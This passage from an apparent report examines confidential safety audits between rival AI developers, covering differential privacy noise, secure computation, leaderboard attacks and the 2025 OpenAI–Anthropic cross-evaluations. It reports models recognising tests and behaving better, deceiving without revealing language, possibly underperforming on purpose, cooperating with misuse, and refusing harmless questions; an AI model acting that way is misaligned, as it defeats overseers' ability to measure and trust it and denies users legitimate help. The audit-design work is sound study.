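Take two versions of B's test, D and D′, that differ in a single question. A randomised function M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

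P( M(D) ∈ S ) ≤ e^ε · P( M(D′) ∈ S ) + δ

Here ε is the privacy budget and δ is a tiny allowance for failure, often zero. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, no result can be more than 2.72 times as likely under one version as under the other. If A starts out thinking B is equally likely to have used question X or question Y, the result can raise A's confidence in either one to at most 73 percent. With ε = 0.1 the limit is 52.5 percent, and with ε = 5 it is 99.3 percent, which is almost no protection. The guarantee holds even if A knows every other question in the test.

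For a numerical result, the usual method is the Laplace mechanism. It adds noise *x* with density

(1/2b) e^(−|x|/b), where b = Δ/ε

Δ is the sensitivity, the most that one record can change the result. For a count of correct answers, Δ is 1. Suppose ε = 1 and the parties publish a count of 815. The probability of this result is proportional to e⁻³ if the true count is 812 and to e⁻² if it is 813. The ratio is e, the maximum the definition allows when ε = 1.

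The noise also protects against comparing two audits that differ by one question. Each count has its own noise, so the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of two questions, which hides a true difference of one.

Differential privacy complements MPC by limiting what the result reveals about any one record. Fienberg and colleagues call the security their method provides "orthogonal" to the kind that noise provides, and an audit can use both. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann survey such combinations in *SoK* (2026) and point out that the differential privacy parameter δ can then never be exactly zero, because someone might break the encryption. With typical security settings, this possibility adds a negligible amount to δ.

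### What the noise costs on 1,000 questions

If B's test has 1,000 questions, one question changes the accuracy by at most 0.001. At ε = 1, the Laplace noise has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.001, or 0.14 percentage points. The score is uncertain anyway because the 1,000 questions are only a sample of those B could have asked. For a model that gets 80 percent right, this sampling error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 points. The noise increases the total error by less than 1 percent.

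Repeated releases require much more noise in each score. Under simple composition, the privacy budgets of all releases from the same data add up. If A and B spread a total of ε = 1 evenly over 100 scores, each score gets ε = 0.01 and its noise has a standard deviation of 14 points. A model that scores 80 percent could easily appear to score 66 or 94. Even if they split the same budget over only about nine scores, the noise in each would match the sampling error.

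Adding up the privacy loss from each score overstates the total, and tighter accounting methods exist for Gaussian noise. If the parties accept a δ of one in a million, the noise on each of the 100 scores falls to about 5 points, which is still four times the sampling error.

Scores for ten subjects together use no more of the budget than a single score if each question belongs to only one subject, because changing a question then affects only one of the ten scores. With 100 questions per subject, the noise is 1.4 points and the sampling error is 4 points. But in a table with 1,000 entries and one question in each, the noise on every entry would be larger than the difference between a right and a wrong answer. A second breakdown of the same questions, for example by language, needs its own share of the budget.

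Small tests need more noise because each question counts for more of the score. With 50 questions, the noise at ε = 1 is 2.8 points. Baykara and colleagues found the same problem with the AUC. An earlier noise-based method worked well on 458,407 test records, but its results were unusable on small test sets.

After adding the noise, the parties can round the score or cap it at 100 percent without using more of the privacy budget, because nothing anyone does to a differentially private result can weaken the guarantee unless they consult the private data again.

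### Private logistic regression

Three years before the secure regression protocol, Chaudhuri and Monteleoni (2008), in *Privacy-preserving logistic regression*, worked out how to release coefficients that protect each record. With outcomes yᵢ written as 1 or −1, they choose the β that minimises

½λ‖β‖² + (1/n) Σ log(1 + e^(−yᵢ xᵢ·β))

The first term penalises large coefficients, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, a single record could change β a lot. If the parties scale the features so that every xᵢ has length at most 1, replacing one record moves the best β by at most 2/(nλ).

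The simpler of their two methods adds a vector to the finished β, with a random direction and an average length of 2d/(nλε), where *d* is the number of features. With 20 features, λ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the average length is 0.08 for 50,000 records, which would usually be tolerable. For 500 records it is 8, and the noise would probably be much larger than the coefficients.

The other method adds the noise before the fit. It draws a random vector *b* and adds (b·β)/n to the quantity being minimised. This blocks the attack in which B, knowing every record but one, recovers the last record from the coefficients. That attack relies on the records' contributions to the gradient adding up to zero. With the extra term, their sum depends on *b*, which B doesn't know. Replacing one record shifts the *b* that would have produced the released β by a distance of at most 2. Chaudhuri and Monteleoni choose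 the distribution of *b* so that its density changes by a factor of at most e^ε over that distance.

They tested both methods on 17,500 simulated records with ten features. The plots that accompany the results use a strict ε of 0.1.

| Test errors | Ordinary regression | Noise added to β | Noise added before the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanly separable data | 0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| Data with some wrong labels | 5.3% | 32.6% | 19.0% |

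Adding noise before the fit is clearly better, but it still lowers accuracy by about 14 percentage points. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (Chaudhuri, Monteleoni and Sarwate, 2009) extends both methods to other classifiers and adds a private way to choose settings such as λ. If A and B tried several values of λ on their pooled records and kept the best, the choice itself would depend on private data.

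The penalty also pulls the coefficients towards zero, so if the companies published them as findings, a feature that helps attackers would look less important than it is. *Optimal Debiased Inference on Privatized Data via Indirect Estimation and Parametric Bootstrap* (2025) notes this bias and proposes confidence intervals that allow for it.

Pentyala (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in AI*, combines the two lines of work by training a logistic regression on secret shares and adding noise to β before anyone sees it. The method achieved the highest accuracy in a 2021 competition to predict a heart disease from different hospitals' insurance claims. The results for two data holders used ε = 3, which allows an attacker's confidence about a record to rise from 50 to 95 percent.

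To add this noise to the protocol of Fienberg and colleagues, A and B would also have to fix the numbers of rounds and inversion steps in advance, because the protocol releases both numbers and the noise on β doesn't protect them. The privacy proofs also assume that the fit reaches the exact minimum. A run that stops early, as the one on household data probably did, would need a separate proof.

### Drawing noise that nobody knows

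A and B need a source of noise that neither controls, because anyone who knows the noise can subtract it, and whoever chooses it can also change the score.

Each party could add noise to the result, but it could later subtract its own noise, so each party's noise would have to be enough to protect the result alone. With two parties, this raises the standard deviation of the accuracy score only from 0.14 to 0.20 points and takes almost no computation. The method works if both parties are semi-honest, but a malicious A could add 30 correct answers to its score and claim that they were noise.

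An institute could draw the noise for the developers, provided it never sees the noisy score, because it could work out the exact score from the two.

The safest option is to generate the noise as secret shares. In Pentyala's example, two servers hold shares of 100 and 300 and want to release a noisy sum. They jointly generate shares of the noise, 3 and 4, and add them to their shares of the sum. The servers then reveal the noisy sum, 407, and neither knows that the noise was 7.

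Fu and Wang (2026), in *Revisiting Continuous Noise Sampling for Multi-Party Differential Privacy*, build such noise from hidden biased coins. For a count at ε = 1, the procedure is as follows:

1. The parties toss coins worth 1, 2, 4 and so on. These come up with probabilities of 26.9, 11.9 and 1.8 percent, falling quickly after that. The size of the noise is one plus the value of the coins that come up.
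2. A fair coin decides whether the noise is positive or negative.
3. Another coin sets the noise to zero 46 percent of the time.
4. The parties add the hidden noise to the hidden count and open only the sum.

Each extra unit of noise is then less likely than the previous one by a factor of *e*, as the Laplace mechanism requires.

Many earlier systems drew noise of a standard size and multiplied it by a scale *s*. Fu and Wang show that this can destroy the protection. Computers store numbers on a grid, and multiplying by *s* leaves gaps between the values the noise can take. For example, if the grid is the whole numbers and *s* is 10, the noise can only be 0, ±10, ±20 and so on. A published count of 822 could then come from a true count of 812 but not from 813. Real systems use a much finer grid, but the noise has the same kind of gaps.

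Fu and Wang tested this on the noise methods of two systems, Orchard and DP-BREM+. Neither system's public code included the method described in its paper, so Fu and Wang rebuilt both methods from the descriptions. When *s* was 2 or more, their attack could almost always tell which of two datasets differing in one record had been used. A smaller ε requires a larger *s*, so the settings meant to give the most privacy were the easiest to attack. Their list of six vulnerable designs includes two from papers Pentyala co-wrote. A and B would therefore need to check the noise code as carefully as the encryption.

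Even slow methods are fast enough for a single score. Capano and colleagues timed the drawing of one noise value over a simulated long-distance network:

| Noise | Three semi-honest parties | Two parties, one possibly malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace | 6 seconds | 35 seconds |
| Gaussian | 19 seconds | 107 seconds |
| Gaussian restricted to whole numbers | 3.9 minutes | 27 minutes |

All of these times are short compared with the hours or days that MPC needs to run a language model. Fu and Wang toss all their coins in parallel, which made their Laplace method up to 1,300 times as fast as the flawed one it replaces. Their security proof covers semi-honest parties, but they say the same procedure also runs on software that protects against malicious ones.

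Training a neural network privately is much harder. When Capano and colleagues trained a network of about 90,000 parameters on secret shares, differential privacy increased the time for one batch of 500 records from 6.5 seconds to more than 20 minutes. Drawing the noise took only about three seconds, and most of the increase came from processing each record separately and limiting its influence on the model. An audit that counts correct answers avoids this work, because each answer can add only 0 or 1 to the count.

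Differential privacy can also reduce the number of computers needed for the computation, by letting the messages between them leak a limited amount of information. A standard one-round protocol for multiplying M secret numbers needs MT + 1 computers to withstand T colluding ones, so multiplying three numbers takes four computers if one may be dishonest. *Differentially Private Secure Multiplication* (2026) describes a protocol that needs fewer computers but allows this leakage and gives a less accurate product. Rivals would have little reason to use it, since ordinary MPC keeps the leaked information secret.

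### Controls that don't use noise

Several simpler rules each block a particular attack.

| Control | Attack it blocks | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pass mark or rounded score | Scoring rules that pack many answers into the digits of one number | A single answer, if a party can move the total to the edge of a rounding step |
| Minimum number of questions per score | Detailed tables with one or two questions per entry | The difference between two large tests |
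| Fixed number of runs | Attacks that combine many scores | Whatever one or two scores reveal |
| Retiring used questions | Leaks that build up over several audits | Leaks about the current test |
| Review of the agreed function | Rigged weights and hidden side values | Leaks that neither side notices |
| The Ladder | Learning from small changes in a leaderboard score | Attacks that improve step by step or use several accounts |

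Even a rounded score can reveal whether a model answers a particular question correctly. Suppose the parties round to the nearest 5 percentage points. B could include easy questions that any model gets right and, over several runs, adjust their number until a single correct answer decides which way the score rounds. Replacing one easy question with the question B is curious about then shows whether the model gets it right. The same method works with a pass mark. Adding noise before rounding prevents this, as in the noisy pass mark that Buchsbaum and colleagues proposed.

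A minimum sample should also apply to differences between tests. A rule that every score must cover at least 100 questions would still allow one audit with 1,000 questions and another with the same 1,000 plus one more, and comparing the two scores could reveal the result on the added question. The parties could allow a new run only if at least 100 questions have changed.

A limit on runs is easy to enforce and very effective against leaderboard attacks. On a test of 500 yes-or-no questions, the majority-vote attack could raise a guesser's score from 50 to about 53 percent with ten submissions and to about 71 percent with 500. The limit has to apply to each company rather than each product.

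Retiring questions gives each new test a fresh privacy budget. This works well for questions that are easy to write, but an institute with 500 expert-written questions can't realistically replace them all after every audit. It could instead retire a fifth of them each time, and stop using any question once the audits that included it have used up its budget.

Reviewing the agreed function protects against a dishonest scoring rule. In Trask and colleagues' system, each side can upload a mock version of its model or test so that the other can try out its own code before the real run. A could then test B's scoring code on invented results. If the code used the severity weights 1, 2, 4 and 8, A would see 16 different totals for four questions instead of the five that a plain count gives, a sign that the rule reveals too much.

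Noise helps here too, if the parties scale it to the largest weight. If that weight is 8, the noise at ε = 1 has a standard deviation of 11, while the total ranges from 0 to 15. For scores based on a model's stated probabilities, the parties need to cap what each question can add, because one very confident wrong answer could otherwise change the total by any amount.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions. It shows a contestant a new score only if that score beats their previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

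In the version that needs no tuning, the margin is s/√n, where *n* is the number of questions and *s* is the standard deviation of the question-by-question differences between the two submissions. If a new model and the previous best give different results on 40 of 500 questions, the margin is about 1.3 percentage points. If the new model wins 25 of the 40 and loses 15, it is 2 points better and its score appears. If it wins 22 and loses 18, it is only 0.8 points better, and A sees the old score.

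This defeats the majority-vote attack because most random guesses now give the attacker no information. Each success also raises the score that the next one must beat, so the number of successes grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the attack badly distorted Kaggle's usual scores but barely affected the Ladder's. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition with 200 teams, and the rankings hardly changed.

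The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than these results suggest. With 500 questions and ten submissions, the proven bound allows an error of about 37 percentage points at 95 percent confidence. The bound also applies to the accuracy of the leaderboard, not the privacy of any one answer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* adds that the number of test questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a contestant holds.

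The Ladder has a more basic flaw for safety audits, which is that it shows the best score so far, as suits a competition. If A's next model is more dangerous than its last, the Ladder would keep displaying the old, safer score. B could use the Ladder while A is still improving a model, but the final audit of each release needs its own score.

### What a noisy score still reveals

Differential privacy protects individual records, not general facts about the data. In Pentyala's example, a study may reveal that 60 percent of a population has some trait, but not whether Alice has it. Similarly, if A's model gets nearly every question right, B can be fairly sure that the model got question 17 right. The definition permits this because B would have drawn the same conclusion from the other 999 questions.

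The subject matter of a test is also a general fact. Suppose 200 of B's 1,000 questions are about viruses, and A enters one normal model and one trained to fail on that topic. Their scores could differ by up to 20 points, and noise of 0.14 points would not hide the gap. Protecting a group of *k* questions as strongly as a single one takes *k* times as much noise, which for 200 questions is 28 points. Near-copies cause the same problem on a smaller scale. If B's test contains 20 versions of one question, a budget of ε = 1 for each version protects the underlying idea only to ε = 20.

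When companies pool records of their failures, each probably cares more about hiding its overall history of failures than any single incident. Record-level privacy hides only the single incidents. Of the 22 systems that Capano and colleagues reviewed, only 27 percent protect everything one user contributes. That protection is feasible with thousands of users, but if one company supplies half the data, noise large enough to hide its contribution would make the result useless.

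Differential privacy for test questions does not protect the model's weights. Replacing A's whole model could change the score from 0 to 100 percent, so hiding A's choice of model at ε = 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 141 percentage points. The weights are safe in a score-only audit because a score is far too short to contain them. If the parties released complete token scores instead, noise meant to protect one question would not guarantee that the weights stayed private.

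The commercially sensitive fact may be that A's model did badly. If it refused only 41 percent of dangerous requests, the noisy score will still be close to 41, because the noise is kept small enough for the score to be useful. Releasing only "fail" would hide how badly the model did, but not that it failed. If A wants to keep the failure itself from a competitor, the agreed function has to send the result to someone other than the competitor.

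## Is a final score enough for an audit?

A count of correct answers is safe to release because it leaves out almost everything the model did. But an auditor who sees only the count can't explain a failure, find a faulty question or notice that the model recognised the test. OpenAI and Anthropic encountered all three problems when they tested each other's models in 2025, but they could read the models' answers.

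### What the two companies found in 2025

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models, and both published their findings in August. OpenAI sent its prompts to Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through Anthropic's public interface (OpenAI, 2025). Both companies relaxed some external safeguards on their models to allow the tests. OpenAI didn't need Claude's weights, but no technical measure kept Anthropic from reading OpenAI's prompts.

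Anthropic ran simulated scenarios about misuse, sycophancy, sabotage and self-preservation. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model appeared seriously misaligned. OpenAI's o3 was the most robust, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated with misuse more often.

The table separates what a score would have shown from what someone had to read the transcripts to learn.

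| Test | What a score shows | What only transcripts show |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping a password secret (OpenAI) | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100 percent | How the models reasoned about the attacks |
| Factual questions without web search (OpenAI) | Claude models refused up to 70 percent of the time | Some refusals were needless, such as declining on privacy grounds to name a wedding venue |
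| Disguised harmful requests (OpenAI) | Claude models did slightly worse than o3 and o4-mini | Most of the gap came from grading errors |
| Harmful requests in rare languages (OpenAI) | Claude models sometimes resisted | They seemed not to understand the language |
| Deception under pressure (OpenAI) | How often each model schemed | Some models suspected a test |
| Cooperation with misuse (Anthropic) | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini cooperated more often than o3 | The help included detailed instructions for making drugs |

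The grading errors matter most for a joint audit, because MPC would have reproduced them exactly. OpenAI used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 disguised versions, and an automatic grader. In one prompt, a landlord who despises babies, old people and disabled people asks what to tell prospective tenants instead of admitting this. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused outright, but failed Opus 4, which gave only lawful advice, such as applying the same criteria to every applicant.

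Suppose two models both respond safely to 96 percent of prompts. The grader wrongly fails 2 percent of the safe answers from the first model, which refuses bluntly, and 10 percent of those from the second, which redirects the user politely. If the grader catches every unsafe answer, the models score 94 and 86 percent. A and B would see a gap of eight points and could not tell that the grader had caused it.

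Some answers broke the rules of the test for good reasons. In one conversation, the model was told to speak only in poems, and a user then described a friend's apparent allergic reaction. All the models dropped the poetry and gave plain emergency advice. The test scored this as a failure, though OpenAI considers it a success.

For the deception tests, OpenAI ran 13 scenarios 100 times each. In some runs, a model wrote in its reasoning that the situation might be a test, which makes its good behaviour harder to interpret. Suppose a model refuses 60 percent of dangerous requests in normal use, but recognises three quarters of the test prompts as tests and refuses all of those. It will score 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 90 percent, the same as a model that recognises none of them and refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests in normal use.

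Reading a model's reasoning helps but isn't enough. OpenAI found that o3 usually wrote openly about its plans to lie, while Opus 4 often avoided such language even when it went on to deceive.

### How much a score can prove

A failing score is often stronger evidence than a passing one. Suppose 95 percent of safe models pass a test, but so do 30 percent of dangerous ones, because the test misses some problems and some models behave differently when they detect a test. If B initially thinks A's model is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, a pass lowers the probability of danger to 24 percent, while a fail raises it to 93 percent.

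Whether a final score is enough also depends on what the test measures. A model can't easily get 450 of 500 difficult biology questions right without knowing the biology, so a high score is good evidence of a dangerous ability even if nobody reads the answers. A low score could mean that the model lacks the knowledge or that it underperformed on purpose. The value of a behaviour score, such as how often a model refuses or deceives, depends much more on the grader and on whether the model behaves the same way outside the test.

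Several groups argue that evaluators need much more than answers from a finished model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which makes their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what that means.

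Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that a model can do serious harm inside the company developing it long before release, and that the risk also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures. Apollo says tests of the final version could not have caught the problem behind the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A score from the finished model would not cover these risks, however many questions the test contained.

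Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that the field is ready for pass-or-fail verification. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught models to do well on the published tests. Outsiders can't help improve these methods if they can't examine the evidence.

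But access alone doesn't guarantee a useful result. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that key companies have promised to give evaluators access.

The best argument for a confidential score is that one side might otherwise refuse to take part, and 9 bits of information are better than no test at all. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that outside evaluation can't be effective unless it protects both sides' secrets.

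This argument is convincing for tests of dangerous knowledge, where a high score is hard to explain away. It is weaker for tests of honesty or restraint, because a good score could reassure people more than the evidence justifies. Rivals should also not accept a score alone when they can get more information. In 2025, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic tested public models and could read the answers.

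### What OpenAI let outside evaluators see

A developer may show a neutral evaluator far more than it would show a competitor. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations whose staff would examine its safety work from inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read their raw reasoning. They can also review some internal tests and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access, but doesn't pay Transluce for the work.

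Transluce controls what its report concludes, but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information, and it can't publish results about internal-only models. An independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. Transluce can also tell the public which requests OpenAI declined and whether these restrictions affected its conclusions.

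Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger project, in which six people worked inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the project's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

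Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for such evaluations yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

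Even with these limits, the evaluators can see much more than a score, but unlike A and B, they don't sell competing frontier models. The two developers could still copy the layered reporting, in which the public, the company and an oversight committee each see a different amount of detail.

### Releasing a few transcripts

A and B could agree on a function that releases more than a score but much less than every answer. No AI developers appear to have used the three designs below in an MPC audit, though parts of the designs resemble existing practice.

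The parties can release only the answers that failed. The protocol already holds a hidden bit *f* for each answer, which is 1 if the answer failed and 0 if it passed. The parties multiply every token of the answer by *f* before revealing it, so passing answers turn into zeros. They should also set a maximum, such as ten failures chosen at random, so that a bad result doesn't expose hundreds of answers.

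This would reveal grading errors like the one about the landlord, but not a model that passed because it recognised the test. The function should therefore also release some passing answers, along with the model's reasoning. If the reasoning mentions a test in 10 percent of passing answers, a random sample of 20 has about an 88 percent chance of including at least one such answer.

A neutral auditor, such as an institute, could read the transcripts of A's failures and report only the number of real failures, grading errors, faulty questions and cases it couldn't classify. B would not see A's most dangerous answers, and it would not have to retire its questions because A had read them. For ten transcripts, the four counts carry about 8 bits, less than the score itself.

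The institute would then know some secrets of both companies, so A and B would again need to trust a third party. But it would see ten answers instead of the whole model and test. Anthropic has accepted a form of outside review before. It published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), its own assessment of the risk that its models might sabotage people's work, alongside an independent review by METR.

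The parties could begin with a multiple-choice test, which takes less computation, and ask for written answers only if the model does badly. At PUMA's speed, ten answers of 300 tokens each would take about ten days on one set of machines, instead of 2.9 years for all 1,000. The commitments from the first stage would stop A from switching to a safer model for the second.

A might refuse to continue after a bad score. In an audit that has already produced written answers, the parties could guard against this by encrypting the transcripts and splitting the key so that any two of A, B and the institute can recover it. If A refused, B would send its part of the key to the institute, which would read the transcripts by itself. A would have to trust B and the institute not to do the same after a passing score.

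The trigger also gives B a reason to write an unfair test if B gets to read the transcripts. Sending them only to the institute removes most of that incentive. Chance can also cause false alarms. With 500 prompts and a pass mark of 90 percent, a model whose true pass rate is 92 percent will fall below the mark about 5 percent of the time. The parties should also open a second stage after a few randomly chosen passes, since a model that passes because it recognises the test would otherwise never face one.

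### What the contract has to settle

Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a greater obstacle than computing. Both would probably be even harder for rivals, because every term could favour one of them.

A and B would first have to decide who chooses the function, because that choice can determine which model wins. In OpenAI's factual tests, Claude models made few errors because they often refused to answer, while o3 answered far more questions, with more right answers and more wrong ones. Suppose one model gives 15 right answers, 15 wrong ones and 70 refusals, and another gives 45 right, 45 wrong and 10 refusals. The first wins if the function counts errors, and the second wins if it counts correct answers. A and B could report all three counts or let an institute choose the function before either enters a model.

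B's test may also favor one company's models without B intending it. OpenAI had developed almost all of its deception scenarios against its own smaller reasoning models, and warned that this made direct comparisons difficult.

The contract should also state **who receives the result and whether anyone may publish it**. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists arrangements ranging from evaluators publishing without the company's approval to the company publishing a report after its own review. Both companies should decide on publication before the test, because if A can veto publication once it knows its score, the public will mostly see good scores. A score contains no intellectual property to remove before publication, so A would have little reason other than embarrassment to object.

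If B receives any answers, the contract needs to limit what B may do with them, including whether it may train on them. Relations between rivals can deteriorate quickly. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that, in the same month the companies published their joint tests, Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools over an alleged breach of its terms of service. Anthropic expected such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing, according to eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other’s AI*.

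**Competition law** could restrict what the audit reveals and how the companies use it. In the United States and the European Union, rivals can break the law by exchanging commercially sensitive information, such as plans for unreleased products. A score for an unreleased model might tell B how close A is to a launch. MPC reduces the risk of an illegal exchange by hiding everything except the score, and the companies could reduce it further by testing only released models or sending the scores to an institute.

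Even if the inputs stay hidden, a regulator might object to the agreement itself. If A and B promised each other to hold back any model that failed, the regulator might see two competitors agreeing to limit supply, even if they did it for safety. Legally, it would probably be safer for each company to decide alone how to respond to a failed audit, or for a government to set the pass mark. The companies would need legal advice in every country where they sell their models.

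If each company decides how to respond, it may do nothing, or nothing that outsiders can see. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk from outside evaluations. For 154 of them (86 percent), it found no specific and proportionate public response that the company attributed to the finding. Companies may have acted privately, but responses to a bare score would be even harder to trace because a score doesn't identify a particular fault to fix. The contract could at least require A to state publicly what it did after a failure.

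### The deadline of 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have each promised the White House to hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the commitments are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

Each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timeline for technical safety controls by the same day. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review compliance.

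The listed commitment is only to hire an auditor. It doesn't specify whether the auditor should see transcripts, internal tests or just a score, and it doesn't require the six companies to test one another's models.
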